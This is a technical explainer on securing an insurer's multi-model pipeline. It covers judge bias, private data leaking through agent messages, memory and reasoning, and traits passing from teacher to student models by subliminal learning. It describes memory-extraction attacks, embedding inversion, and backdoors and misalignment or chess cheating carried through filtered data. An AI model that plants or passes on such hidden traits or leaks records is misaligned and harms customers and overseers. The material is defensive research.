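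A panel dilutes the bias of any one judge. If one judge in a panel of eight has the clinical judges' average bias of 1.22 positions, averaging the panel's ranks reduces the effect on an answer to 0.15 positions. But if half the panel comes from A's family, much of the bias may remain, and eight judges cost about eight times as much as one. In a panel of three that decides by majority vote, A's own model might cast the deciding vote when the other two judges disagree. A panel of fewer than eight judges, with none from A's or B's family, is a better use of the money.

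#### Reasoning, rubrics and reference answers

Asking the judge to reason first gives mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to pick their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length improved most. Roytburg and colleagues, using the added control for wrong answers, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models often became more biased.

Detailed scoring criteria do not seem to help either. Ansari and colleagues measured a bias of 1.22 positions with five criteria and 1.26 without them. A judge that misreads the policy will apply even detailed criteria wrongly.

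If a reference answer states that the policy covers root canal treatment, C can check answers against it instead of relying on the belief it shares with A. Where the answer is a number or a yes-or-no decision, a program can compare it with the reference, so a preference about authors can't affect the result. Free-text explanations still need a judge, and C could still favour A's style when both answers agree with the reference. The staff should also write the reference without help from A, because C may otherwise reward A's answer for resembling the reference.

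## Limiting what messages, memory and reasoning carry forward

Judge C receives a summary of the case along with the two answers, and in many designs it would also receive notes, messages and other models' reasoning. This working text usually contains more of the customer's record than the reply to the customer does. A model that hands over a task tends to pass on every detail, because it cannot predict which ones the next model will need. A model that reasons before answering copies private facts into its reasoning. Notes in a shared memory remain after the case closes. Many memory systems also store embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and an attacker can turn these back into words.

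### How much the working text leaks

*AgentLeak* measured this with 1,000 tasks from four sectors. A typical task came with 29 private fields, and the agents needed three of them. Two experts in each sector decided which fields were necessary, and any other field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak. Five models attempted each task, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which one agent delegated work to the other. The table shows the results for the pairs.

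| Channel | Example in the insurer's pipeline | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | The reply to the customer | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | The summary of the case | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Notes on earlier claims | 46.7% |
| Tool-call arguments | A search of the policy database | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| Logs and visible reasoning | A's reasoning about the claim | Over 60% for every model |
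| Tool results | The record that the database returns | Not measured at scale |
| Finished files | D's training file | Not measured at scale |

The first three figures come from 4,979 runs, and the next two from a sample of 100 tasks per model. Single agents leaked in 43.2% of their final outputs, so splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in final outputs. But 68.9% of the two-agent runs leaked in at least one of the first three channels.

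An audit of final outputs would have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked, and 72% of those in healthcare. The paper's figure of 41.7% for missed violations is the share of all runs that leaked in messages or memory but not in the final output (68.9% minus 27.2%).

Half the tasks included an attack, such as a malicious instruction in a document, but messages leaked about as often in runs without an attack (69.3%) as in runs with the strongest kind (66.3%). Most of the leakage therefore came from agents doing their ordinary work.

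All five models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems. Even among these five, the share of runs with a leaking message ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large.

The strict definition of a leak also covers cases where no outsider learns anything, such as when one agent sends another an unnecessary diagnosis and both run on the same company's servers. *AgentLeak* classes this as a failure of data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should use no more personal data than it needs, and does not claim that it amounts to a breach. The 68.8% is therefore not the rate at which outsiders read medical records. The strict definition is right for C, because the insurer's rule limits what reaches C, but it would be too strict for a message from A to the summariser, which already has the record.

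### Where a secret travels

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* took 485 of the same tasks and varied the number of agents and who could message whom. The layouts were a star with one coordinator, a peer-to-peer network and a two-level hierarchy. The share of tasks with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the share in which a private value reached an agent added by the layout rose from 0% with two agents to as much as 52.2% in the hierarchy.

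The two-agent layout's rate is 0% because it has no added agents. Comparing layouts with seven agents each is more informative. Without attacks, the value reached an added agent in 35.3% of tasks in the star, 44.1% in the peer-to-peer network and 49.9% in the hierarchy. This order depends on the software, however. The hierarchy leaked less than the peer-to-peer network when the researchers switched from LangGraph to AutoGen, another framework that passes information between agents.

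The choice of framework mattered more than the layout. With the same model and tasks, leakage ranged from 0.29% under Google ADK to 43.38% under AutoGen. Four of the eight frameworks leaked at rates of 21% or more, and the other four at less than 0.7%. The differences among the lower four were too small to rank them. Some of these low-leakage frameworks also garbled the values they passed on. Under LlamaIndex, only 36% of the checkable values were correct, compared with 87% under AutoGen. The gap between the two groups remained when the researchers counted only exact values.

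Disclosure also varied by model. In layouts with added agents, GPT-5-mini disclosed a value to one of them in 57% to 66% of tasks, compared with 9% to 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it forwarded internal notes in 36% of cases and criminal histories in 64%. A test that used only account numbers would have made Gemini look much safer than it was.

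In AutoGen's hierarchy, a value reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when that agent was one step away, but in 2.8% when another agent had to relay it. In LangGraph's hierarchy, the figures were 55.9% and 60.3%. One likely reason for the difference is that LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read, while AutoGen's agents have to repeat a value in each new message. The insurer should therefore build a separate input for each stage instead of giving every stage the same growing transcript.

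A shared transcript also gives each later stage another chance to repeat a secret. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *PRISM*, express the chance that at least one stage does so as

P(leak) = 1 − Π<sub>j</sub> (1 − p<sub>j</sub>)

where p<sub>j</sub> is the chance that stage j repeats the secret if no earlier stage has. With three later stages and a 20% chance at each, the total is 49%.

### Sending fields instead of prose

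The simplest way to limit a message is to replace it with a form. The insurer's summariser could return only the policy clause number, the claim date and a reason for the refusal chosen from a fixed list. A program would reject anything else. This would block a phrase such as "given the earlier cancer diagnosis", unless the form has a free-text box for comments. Cases that do not fit the form can go to staff.

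A form helps because most leaks in prose are paraphrases. When *AgentLeak* sorted a sample of its leaks, 82% restated a private fact in other words, 8% repeated a planted canary, and 10% repeated an identifier in a standard format. A filter that searches for known patterns would have missed most of them.

The fields can still reveal private information when combined. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* looked for cases where someone could infer a private value from text that did not disclose it, and confirmed none among 179,098 instances and pairs. But *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), which tests whether agents combine private fragments into a sensitive conclusion, reports leaks in 89.4% of final answers. The risk depends on what the fragments are, so the insurer's probe should cover the completed forms too.

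A form should not ask a model to confirm a private value. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, agents disclosed the value in 25.9% of the turns that asked them to confirm or correct it, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) found the same weakness in models strictly instructed to protect other people's records. The open model Apertus 70B gave away private data in response to 4% of direct requests, but 95% of requests to correct a wrong social security number or diagnosis. If a stage needs to check an account number, an ordinary program can compare it with the number on record and return "match" or "no match" to a stage authorized to receive the result.

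### Filtering by recipient

Forms cannot replace the answers from A and B, because C has to judge their wording. The customer may read about the diagnosis, but C may not. The insurer can keep the original answers for the customer and filter both the same way before sending copies to C, for example by changing "your colonoscopy" to "the procedure".

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* describes a filter of this kind, called RECONS. It works in three steps:

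1. Find values that may be private, using patterns, software that recognises names and similar entities, and a language model.
2. Look up whether the recipient may have each value.
3. Leave authorised values alone and disguise the rest. An account number becomes another number in the same format, a name becomes a consistent false name, and a sensitive phrase is either reworded or deleted.

The researchers tested it on 405 tasks that they had not used to develop it. Without a filter, an unauthorized reader could still read 96.7% of the values that needed protection.

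| Filter | Unauthorised values still readable | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, an open-source tool for removing personal data | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Delete every private value found | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Fixed list of permitted fields, whoever the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS protects about as much as deleting everything, while keeping far more of what the recipients were entitled to see. But the 94.1% comes from only 303 values in 10 of the 405 tasks. The paper also gives 0% as the share kept without any filter, which is strange, because an unaltered message should keep everything. RECONS plausibly keeps much more than deletion does, but exactly how much more is uncertain.

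The fixed list did almost as well as RECONS on the first measure and better on the second. In a pipeline like the insurer's, where the designer knows in advance who receives what, one fixed list per stage should be enough. Checking the recipient of each message matters more when agents choose whom to contact.

Neither kind of list helps when the filter misses a value. Such misses caused 95.5% of the remaining disclosures under RECONS. RECONS left 17.6% of values such as names and addresses readable, but 55.7% of values whose sensitivity depends on their meaning, such as diagnoses and legal strategies.

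During development, the detector found 85.3% of identifiers in messages but only 39.2% in tool-call arguments and 40.5% in entries written to memory, both of which store values in separate fields. This is probably because its recognisers rely on the surrounding words, which a bare field lacks.

Because the insurer already holds the customer's record, its program doesn't have to guess which phrases are private, as a general-purpose filter would. It can search C's copy for this customer's diagnosis, treatments and clinic, along with common synonyms. For tool calls and memory, it can block whole fields by name.

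#### What filtering costs

In one passage, *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* cites *AgentLeak* as showing that filtering lowers task success by 4.7 percentage points. In another, it cites *AgentLeak* for a drop of 30 to 65 points. The two figures come from different experiments, and the second is misquoted.

In the first experiment, *AgentLeak* tested 120 tasks with a filter that masked the fields a channel did not need. Leakage through messages and memory fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop in completion is 1.2 to 8.2 percentage points. In the second experiment, *AgentLeak* barred agents from sharing any sensitive information on 50 other tasks, and their success rate fell to between 35% and 65%. The paper gives no starting rate for these tasks, but if it was also 78.6%, the drop was between 14 and 44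 points.

Filtering out information therefore lowers task success by about 5 points when the next stage does not need it, and by several times as much when it does. Most of the 5-point loss came from tasks in which agents had a legitimate reason to share data, which suggests that some lists of permitted fields were too short. The insurer can check for this by reading the cases that fail only when the filter is on. The effect of RECONS on task success is unknown because its developers did not measure it.

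### Stopping a secret as the model writes it

Most filters read a message after the model has finished it. *PRISM* describes one that works during writing, for credentials such as passwords and access keys. Copying a key is more predictable than composing a sentence, so the model's uncertainty about the next token drops as it starts to copy. At each token, the filter combines 16 signals, including this drop and whether the text looks like a credential, into a risk score between 0 and 1:

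r<sub>t</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·f<sub>t</sub> + b)</sup>)

Here f<sub>t</sub> is the list of signals at token t, and w and b are weights learned from examples. The filter lets low-risk tokens through, masks medium-risk ones and stops the output at a high-risk one. A second check compares short strings in the finished text with scrambled copies of the known secrets.

Tapwal and colleagues tested the PRISM filter on 2,000 artificial tasks, using a chain of four small models that shared one transcript. Without protection, 71.2% of the tasks leaked a credential. An instruction not to reveal secrets reduced this to 49.3%, and the best filter for finished text reduced it to 15.0%. With PRISM, no task leaked, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15% on similar tasks. The paper reports a recall of 0.712 because the researchers divided by all tasks, including the 28.8% that would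 not have leaked anyway, so this figure does not mean that PRISM missed 29% of leaks.

The main version of the filter needs the model's token probabilities, which not every supplier provides. When the filter ran without them, 1.4% of tasks leaked. Its effect on useful output is also unclear, because the paper reports that 89.3% of outputs passed through unmodified, which is hard to reconcile with the need to prevent leaks in 71.2% of tasks.

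For the insurer, this method suits account numbers and passwords better than diagnoses. An ordinary word like "cancer" does not look like a credential, and a model may assign just as high a probability to the next word in a harmless stock phrase.

### Dropping the reasoning

Telling a model to keep private facts out of its reasoning does not work reliably. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models a user's profile and asked whether to share one field in a given situation, such as the user's age when booking a restaurant. They told the models to use placeholders for private values in their reasoning. Across eight models, between 19% and 78% of the reasoning texts contained at least one real value, and seven of the models used a placeholder about 1% of the time or less. In most of the leaks the researchers examined by hand, the model had recalled the value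 it was thinking about.

Longer reasoning reduced leaks in the answers but put private data in the reasoning more often. When the researchers raised reasoning length from 175 to 1,050 tokens in three models, the share of answers without a leak rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by about 12. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* reports a similar result. Turning reasoning on reduced the leak rate in final answers from 89.4% to 81.4%, but some sensitive conclusions appeared only in the reasoning.

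Newer open models have the same problem. Otroshi Shahreza found that between 3% and 49% of replies, depending on the model, exposed a protected record in the reasoning alone. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

Green and colleagues also tried replacing private values with placeholders after the model finished reasoning but before it answered. This improved the privacy of the answers by 3.13 percentage points on average, but the models shared 8.13 points fewer of the fields they should have shared. The insurer can avoid this trade-off by deleting the reasoning only after the answer is complete. A and B can still use every fact in the record, and C receives only their answers. If C needs to know why A reached a conclusion, A can give a short explanation that passes through the same filter as its answer.

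The program should not assume that a model's reasoning always stays out of its answer. In Green and colleagues' tests, models continued reasoning inside the answer 5.55% of the time on average, and one did so 26.4% of the time. A length limit would catch some of these cases, and the filter on C's copy should catch others.

Earlier reasoning can also return through the conversation history, which some suppliers' interfaces preserve between turns. Otroshi Shahreza removed a person's record from the prompt, left it in the model's earlier reasoning, and asked the model what it had found. Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations and Apertus 8B in 2 of 22, while the other models almost never did. Starting a new conversation for each stage removes this route. The insurer can store any reasoning it needs for audits in a log that no later stage can read.

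Deleting the reasoning does not help if the answer itself depends on the secret. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and for 25% of those who did not. For most of the others, it answered "no". If the two groups were equally large, somebody who took every refusal as a "yes" would be right 75% of the time. The model had checked the diagnosis before deciding to refuse. To prevent this, a program should block unauthorised questions before any model reads the record, so that the response is the same whatever the record contains.

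### Expiring memory

In *AgentLeak*, every run that leaked into shared memory also leaked through a message or the final output. The particular danger of shared memory is that a later task, perhaps for another customer, can retrieve what an earlier one left there.

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an attacker can extract this way. For each request, a memory agent retrieved the three or four most similar of 200 stored records and added them to the prompt. The attacker then asked the agent to reveal them. With all five commercial models, the attack recovered every retrieved record in every trial.

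Other sources were harder to extract in full. The attack recovered something from a small collection of documents in 80% to 98% of trials, but recovered everything the agent had retrieved in at most 21%. Results for tools ranged from 27% to 100%, depending on the model and channel. When the researchers removed the explicit request for private data from the tool tests, leakage fell to 6.7% or less. A memory system can therefore look safe when tested with a harmless question, even if a direct request would extract all its contents. These low rates do not contradict the high rates *AgentLeak* found without attacks, because Huang and colleagues measured what an attacker could recover from the exposed output, while *AgentLeak* counted what agents told one another.

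Instructions are a weak defence against such requests, so the insurer should have a program select the current customer's notes first and search only those for similar text. An attacker who tricks the agent then cannot recover anything about other customers. C does not need access to this memory. When the case closes, the program can delete the notes and keep only the outcome, in the same fixed fields as the summary. It can also delete notes at a set deadline, which covers cases that nobody formally closes.

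The same deadline has to apply to embeddings, backups and any search index. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a text from its embedding. The method repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the result with the target embedding and revises the guess. It exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages, which are about 24 words long, enough for a name, a diagnosis and a date. Attacks are unlikely to have become weaker since then. If the insurer deletes its notes but keeps their embeddings, it should assume that it still holds the notes.

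## Training on another model's output without inheriting its traits

Before training its student model, D, on the winning answers, the insurer can delete any that show an unwanted trait. D may still pick up the trait through subliminal learning, from answers that seem unrelated to it. This can happen even if the teacher isn't deliberately encoding a message.

### Passing on a preference through numbers

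Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated the effect in four steps:

1. They made a teacher by giving a model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) saying that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers. A reply might begin "285, 574, 384".
3. They deleted every reply that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
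4. They fine-tuned the original model on the remaining replies, without the owl prompt, and asked the resulting student about its favourite animal.

In tests on GPT-4.1, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite did so 12% of the time. Training on any set of numbers can change a model's answers, so only the difference between the two students is evidence of the teacher's influence.

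The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In another version, the teacher was a misaligned model, which gave harmful answers after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and kept only maths solutions that were correct and showed no misalignment. Students trained on the filtered data still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

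Poor filtering is an unlikely explanation. Cloud and colleagues read the data themselves and prompted language models to classify it, but neither method reliably detected the traits. They also changed the student's base model, the model from which its training starts. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a readable hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because both came from the same earlier checkpoint. The version published in Nature in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, therefore limits the effect to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

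### Why a small step moves the student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students and teachers that start from the same weights. A linear approximation gives the core of the argument. Let θ<sub>0</sub> be the shared starting weights and d the change that gave the teacher its trait. If d is small, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts are

f(θ<sub>0</sub> + d) ≈ f(θ<sub>0</sub>) + J d

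where the matrix J contains the rate at which each output changes with each weight. The student starts at θ<sub>0</sub>, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by J d. If it trains to reduce half the squared difference, one gradient step of size η changes its weights by

Δ = η J<sup>T</sup>J d

The inner product of this step with the teacher's own change is

d · Δ = η d<sup>T</sup>J<sup>T</sup>J d = η ‖J d‖²

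If the student and teacher start from the same weights, the product is a square and cannot be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The product is zero only if the teacher's outputs on these prompts match the original model's. If the student starts from other weights, the gap between the outputs also includes every other difference between the two models, and the product can have either sign.

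The researchers confirmed the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student learned to recognise digits without training on any images of digits or any of the teacher's outputs that represent digits.

The theorem does not show that a large model will acquire a particular trait. Suppose a model has two weights, and the first controls how much it likes owls. The teacher's change is d = (1, −1), and the output on number prompts depends on the weights through J = (1, 2). Then J d = −1, and the student's step is η(−1, −2). Its inner product with d is η, which is positive, so the student moves closer to the teacher overall even though its owl weight falls.

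The theorem also covers only one small step, whereas fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. In the owl experiment, the teacher differed from the original model in its prompt, not its weights, so there was no d. The size of the effect in practice has to be measured by experiment.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Zur and colleagues (2025) proposed an early explanation called token entanglement, in which raising the probability of one token also raises that of another. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "owl" and "087", where putting "087" in a prompt can make a model favour owls. On this account, a teacher that favours owls would write "087" slightly too often, and a student that learned to do the same would come to favour owls.

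Schrodi and colleagues later found that the trait still transferred when they left the entangled tokens out of training. They traced the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would produce different tokens. Ignoring those positions during training removed most of the effect.

Whether the signal lies in the choice of numbers or in their order seems to depend on the model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in a teacher's replies with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. In small Pythia models, 40 to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo models.

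These accounts locate the signal but do not explain how learning to write certain numbers produces a liking for owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector. This is a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations, the values it computes as it processes a text. They calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

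- teacher vector = average activations with the trait prompt − average activations with a neutral prompt
- student vector = average activations after fine-tuning − average activations before it

During training, the student vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher vector. A student trained on ordinary numbers showed almost no such alignment. The researchers then added each vector to the original model to test whether it was sufficient to produce the effect, and removed it to test whether it was necessary.

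| Vector | Added to the original model | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | The model writes numbers that give a student the trait | The teacher's numbers transmit almost none of the trait |
| Student's | The model shows the trait without any fine-tuning | The student loses more than half of its trait behaviour |

The single vector therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the effect in these experiments. It also helps predict which traits a student will acquire. Across 16 animals, the more strongly a vector could make the original Qwen model favour an animal, the more strongly a student tended to acquire that preference (a correlation of 0.75). Students did not acquire a preference for the four animals whose vectors had no effect on the original model.

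The same account explains why transfer usually fails between model families. Adding an owl vector makes a model talk about owls, which a filter can catch, but it also slightly changes unrelated output such as numbers. These side effects differ between models. Steering usually helped a model predict its own trait-influenced numbers, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's trait-influenced numbers.

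### Training methods that do not prevent it

Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only under two conditions, which at first seemed to offer a simple defence. One was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, while LoRA freezes each weight matrix W<sub>0</sub> and learns a correction to it:

W = W<sub>0</sub> + s B A

Here s sets the size of the correction, B has r columns, and A has r rows. A low rank r means the correction can change the matrix in only a few directions. The other condition was an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Under plain gradient descent, a few weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and drowned out the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) also reports no transfer with full fine-tuning. With LoRA,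 transfer peaked at middle ranks.

Later work has overturned both conditions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the peak at middle ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate for each, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, however, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly.

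Plain gradient descent also transferred the trait when the researchers used 100,000 different examples, but not when they repeated 10,000 examples for the same number of steps. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer in a small model using full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent together. The insurer therefore cannot rely on either method to protect D, especially as its training file grows with every claim.

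Holding D close to its starting weights is not a safe defence either. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a rank-256 student barely acquired the cat preference from 10,000 examples. When they penalised the size of its weight changes and tuned the penalty's strength, it acquired the preference about as well as a rank-8 student without a penalty, or better. They tentatively suggest that a preference for cats is a simple change that fits all the sequences slightly better, while memorising each sequence also improves the fit but takes a more complicated change, which the penalty discourages.

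### Fragile in some tests, far-reaching in others

Changing the system prompt can make the trait disappear. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Another student, trained under a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default.

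This doesn't help the insurer much, because it will probably use the same system prompt in training and in service. A test under a different prompt can also miss a trait that customers will encounter. Other differences between training and testing can hide a trait too. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) trained students on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning and saw little of the trait until the test questions also asked for reasoning.

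The choice of question can also hide a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that another trait in the same category gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of 900 combinations of trait and setting. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald".

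A student may learn the subject of its teacher's preference without learning the teacher's opinion of it. In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. But students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites.

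The insurer should test D under its working prompt, using both ordinary claims questions and direct questions about the trait, and should check for related traits. It should compare the results with those of a student whose teacher lacked the trait, as its rule for D requires.

#### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Until recently, the known cases were mostly simple preferences and general misalignment. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested more complicated traits on students that shared their teacher's base model:

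| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters in a phrase, 95.2% accuracy | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Predicts the outputs of a small random neural network, explaining 92% of the variation | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 ordinary answers | 38% | 27% for a linear formula |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name, 95.5% of the time | About 90,000 number sequences | 23.5% | 0.0% for male names |
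| Cheats at chess in nearly every game | 100,000 number sequences | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The rule about French is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The student learned both the trigger and the response from sequences that contained neither names nor French. When the teachers did not cheat at chess, students trained on their numbers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers was not enough by itself to cause the cheating.

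The letter-counting result is closest to the insurer's case, because the student trained on ordinary written answers. In the other three experiments, the student also received the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry far more information than the text. Without those probabilities, the student learned the format of the random network's outputs but could not predict them. The backdoor passed through text alone, but this took 4.5 million sequences, and the rate of French answers peaked at 17.0%.

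These results also limit the steering-vector account, because the student had learned something that one vector at one layer did not reproduce. Dubiński and colleagues trained a vector directly on the random network's task, and it did as well as the student on familiar kinds of input. On inputs that fell between the training values, the vector explained 11% of the variation and the student explained 29%.

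Training on a teacher's ordinary task outputs can also transmit simple traits. In Egan and colleagues' experiments, students trained on news summaries by a teacher that loved whales almost always acquired that preference, but a preference for giraffes never transferred. The reason is unclear. Because transfer varies so much between traits, a test that finds no transfer of one trait is weak evidence that another won't transfer.

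### Choosing a different base

The simplest defence is to start D from a different base model than its teachers. The insurer can do this without knowing which traits A and B have. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They even selected the quarter of each teacher's number sequences that the student's own probabilities linked most closely to the trait. Students named owls in 7 to 29% of answers when they shared a base with their teacher, depending on the model, and in 0.8 to 2.1% when they did not. The Qwen student gave harmful answers 45% of the time with a Qwen teacher and at most 0.4% of the time with the other teachers.

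Dubiński and colleagues likewise found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron, although Nemotron could learn the task directly.

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's does not always prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of small models, and found some transfer in every condition, though the amount varied greatly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though the largest gain in that group was 61 points. The strongest results across Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary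 language.

They found more consistent transfer with on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairings of Qwen2.5 with Qwen3. Some of this transfer came directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When the researchers excluded those names from training in one such pairing, almost none of the preference transferred. The insurer can avoid this route by training D on finished answers rather than token probabilities.

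The meaning of a model's output can also carry traits between model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer between different models is possible when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Feng and colleagues describe one such case, called phantom transfer. A teacher with a hidden preference, for example for the United Kingdom, answered ordinary instructions. A filter and a model judge that had been given the preference then removed every answer that seemed to reveal it, but the remaining answers still influenced students from other families. Later investigations found faint traces of the preference in the answers, and people and model judges could often identify them. D could learn from such traces whatever its base model.

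A different base should therefore greatly reduce subliminal learning from the insurer's answers, but it will not remove every trait, and it would not prevent preference leakage, which comes from the teacher's answers. D's base should differ from A's and B's, and also from C's, because traits can pass through a judge's scores. Models with different product names can share a base, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o do, so the insurer should ask its suppliers which models share one.

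### Removing a known trait

If no suitable base is available, the defence depends on whether the insurer knows the trait. Suppose it knows that A tends to favour it in doubtful cases. The insurer could ignore the divergence tokens in A's answers during training, or remove the steering vector for that trait from D. It could also use inoculation prompting, which here means adding an instruction to favour the insurer to every training example. The instruction then accounts for the bias in the answers, so training puts less pressure on D to favour the insurer in general. The insurer would leave the instruction out when it deploys D.

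Liu and colleagues propose a more direct control. They chose a fixed set of questions and answers related to the trait and measured how the student's probabilities for those answers changed during training. A weighted sum of the changes gives the drift c towards the trait. Training then adds a penalty whenever c leaves a permitted range:

penalty = λ [ max(0, c − c<sub>high</sub>)² + max(0, c<sub>low</sub> − c)² ]

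The student incurs no penalty inside the range, so it can learn the task freely. The method reduced harmful answers in Qwen students from 29.55% to 6.45%, and naming of owls from 30.7% to 1.7%. A preference for dogs fell from 28.9% to 13.6%, compared with 10.3% in the original model. Task accuracy fell by at most 0.14 percentage points for Qwen but by about 4 points for Llama in the animal tests.

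A general penalty for departing from the original model could reduce harmful answers as much as a penalty on drift towards the trait alone, but it would lower accuracy by roughly 12 points. This is compatible with Feng and colleagues' finding that general penalties can strengthen a trait, because they reported the penalty strength that produced the most transfer. A much stronger penalty would probably stop the student from learning anything, including the trait. Penalising only the drift towards the trait avoids this loss of accuracy, but it does not protect against traits nobody has thought to measure.

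### Finding an unknown trait with STIFLE

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, looks for a trait without being told what it is. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes to a similar degree, while different tasks call on its skills to different degrees. One teacher writes datasets for m different tasks, and the designer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. This gives m weight updates, Δ<sub>1</sub> to Δ<sub>m</sub>, with average Δ̄. Their spread is

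S = (1/m) Σ<sub>j</sub> (Δ<sub>j</sub> − Δ̄)(Δ<sub>j</sub> − Δ̄)<sup>T</sup>

and the estimated direction of the trait is

û = S<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄ / ‖S<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S<sup>−1</sup> shrinks the directions in which the updates disagree. Take a model with only two directions, one for the trait and one for a capability such as interpreting a policy. Across tasks, the trait part of the update has mean 1 and variance 0.01, the capability part has mean 3 and variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The average update is (1, 3), which points mostly towards the capability. Dividing each mean by its variance gives

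S<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄ = (1/0.01, 3/1) = (100, 3)

This points almost entirely towards the trait. Scaled to length 1, it is about (0.9996, 0.03).

To remove the trait from an update Δ, the designer subtracts a multiple α of the part that lies along û:

new update = Δ − α (Δ · û) û

If the average update Δ is (1, 3), setting α = 1 gives about (−0.09, 2.97), which nearly removes the trait and reduces the capability by about 1%. An α of 0.92 would bring the trait to zero, so several values are worth trying.

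A much larger α moves the model far along the same line, which can reveal the trait. With α between about 5 and 8, Egan and colleagues' student models mentioned the teacher's animal in answers to unrelated questions. At higher values, their answers became incoherent.

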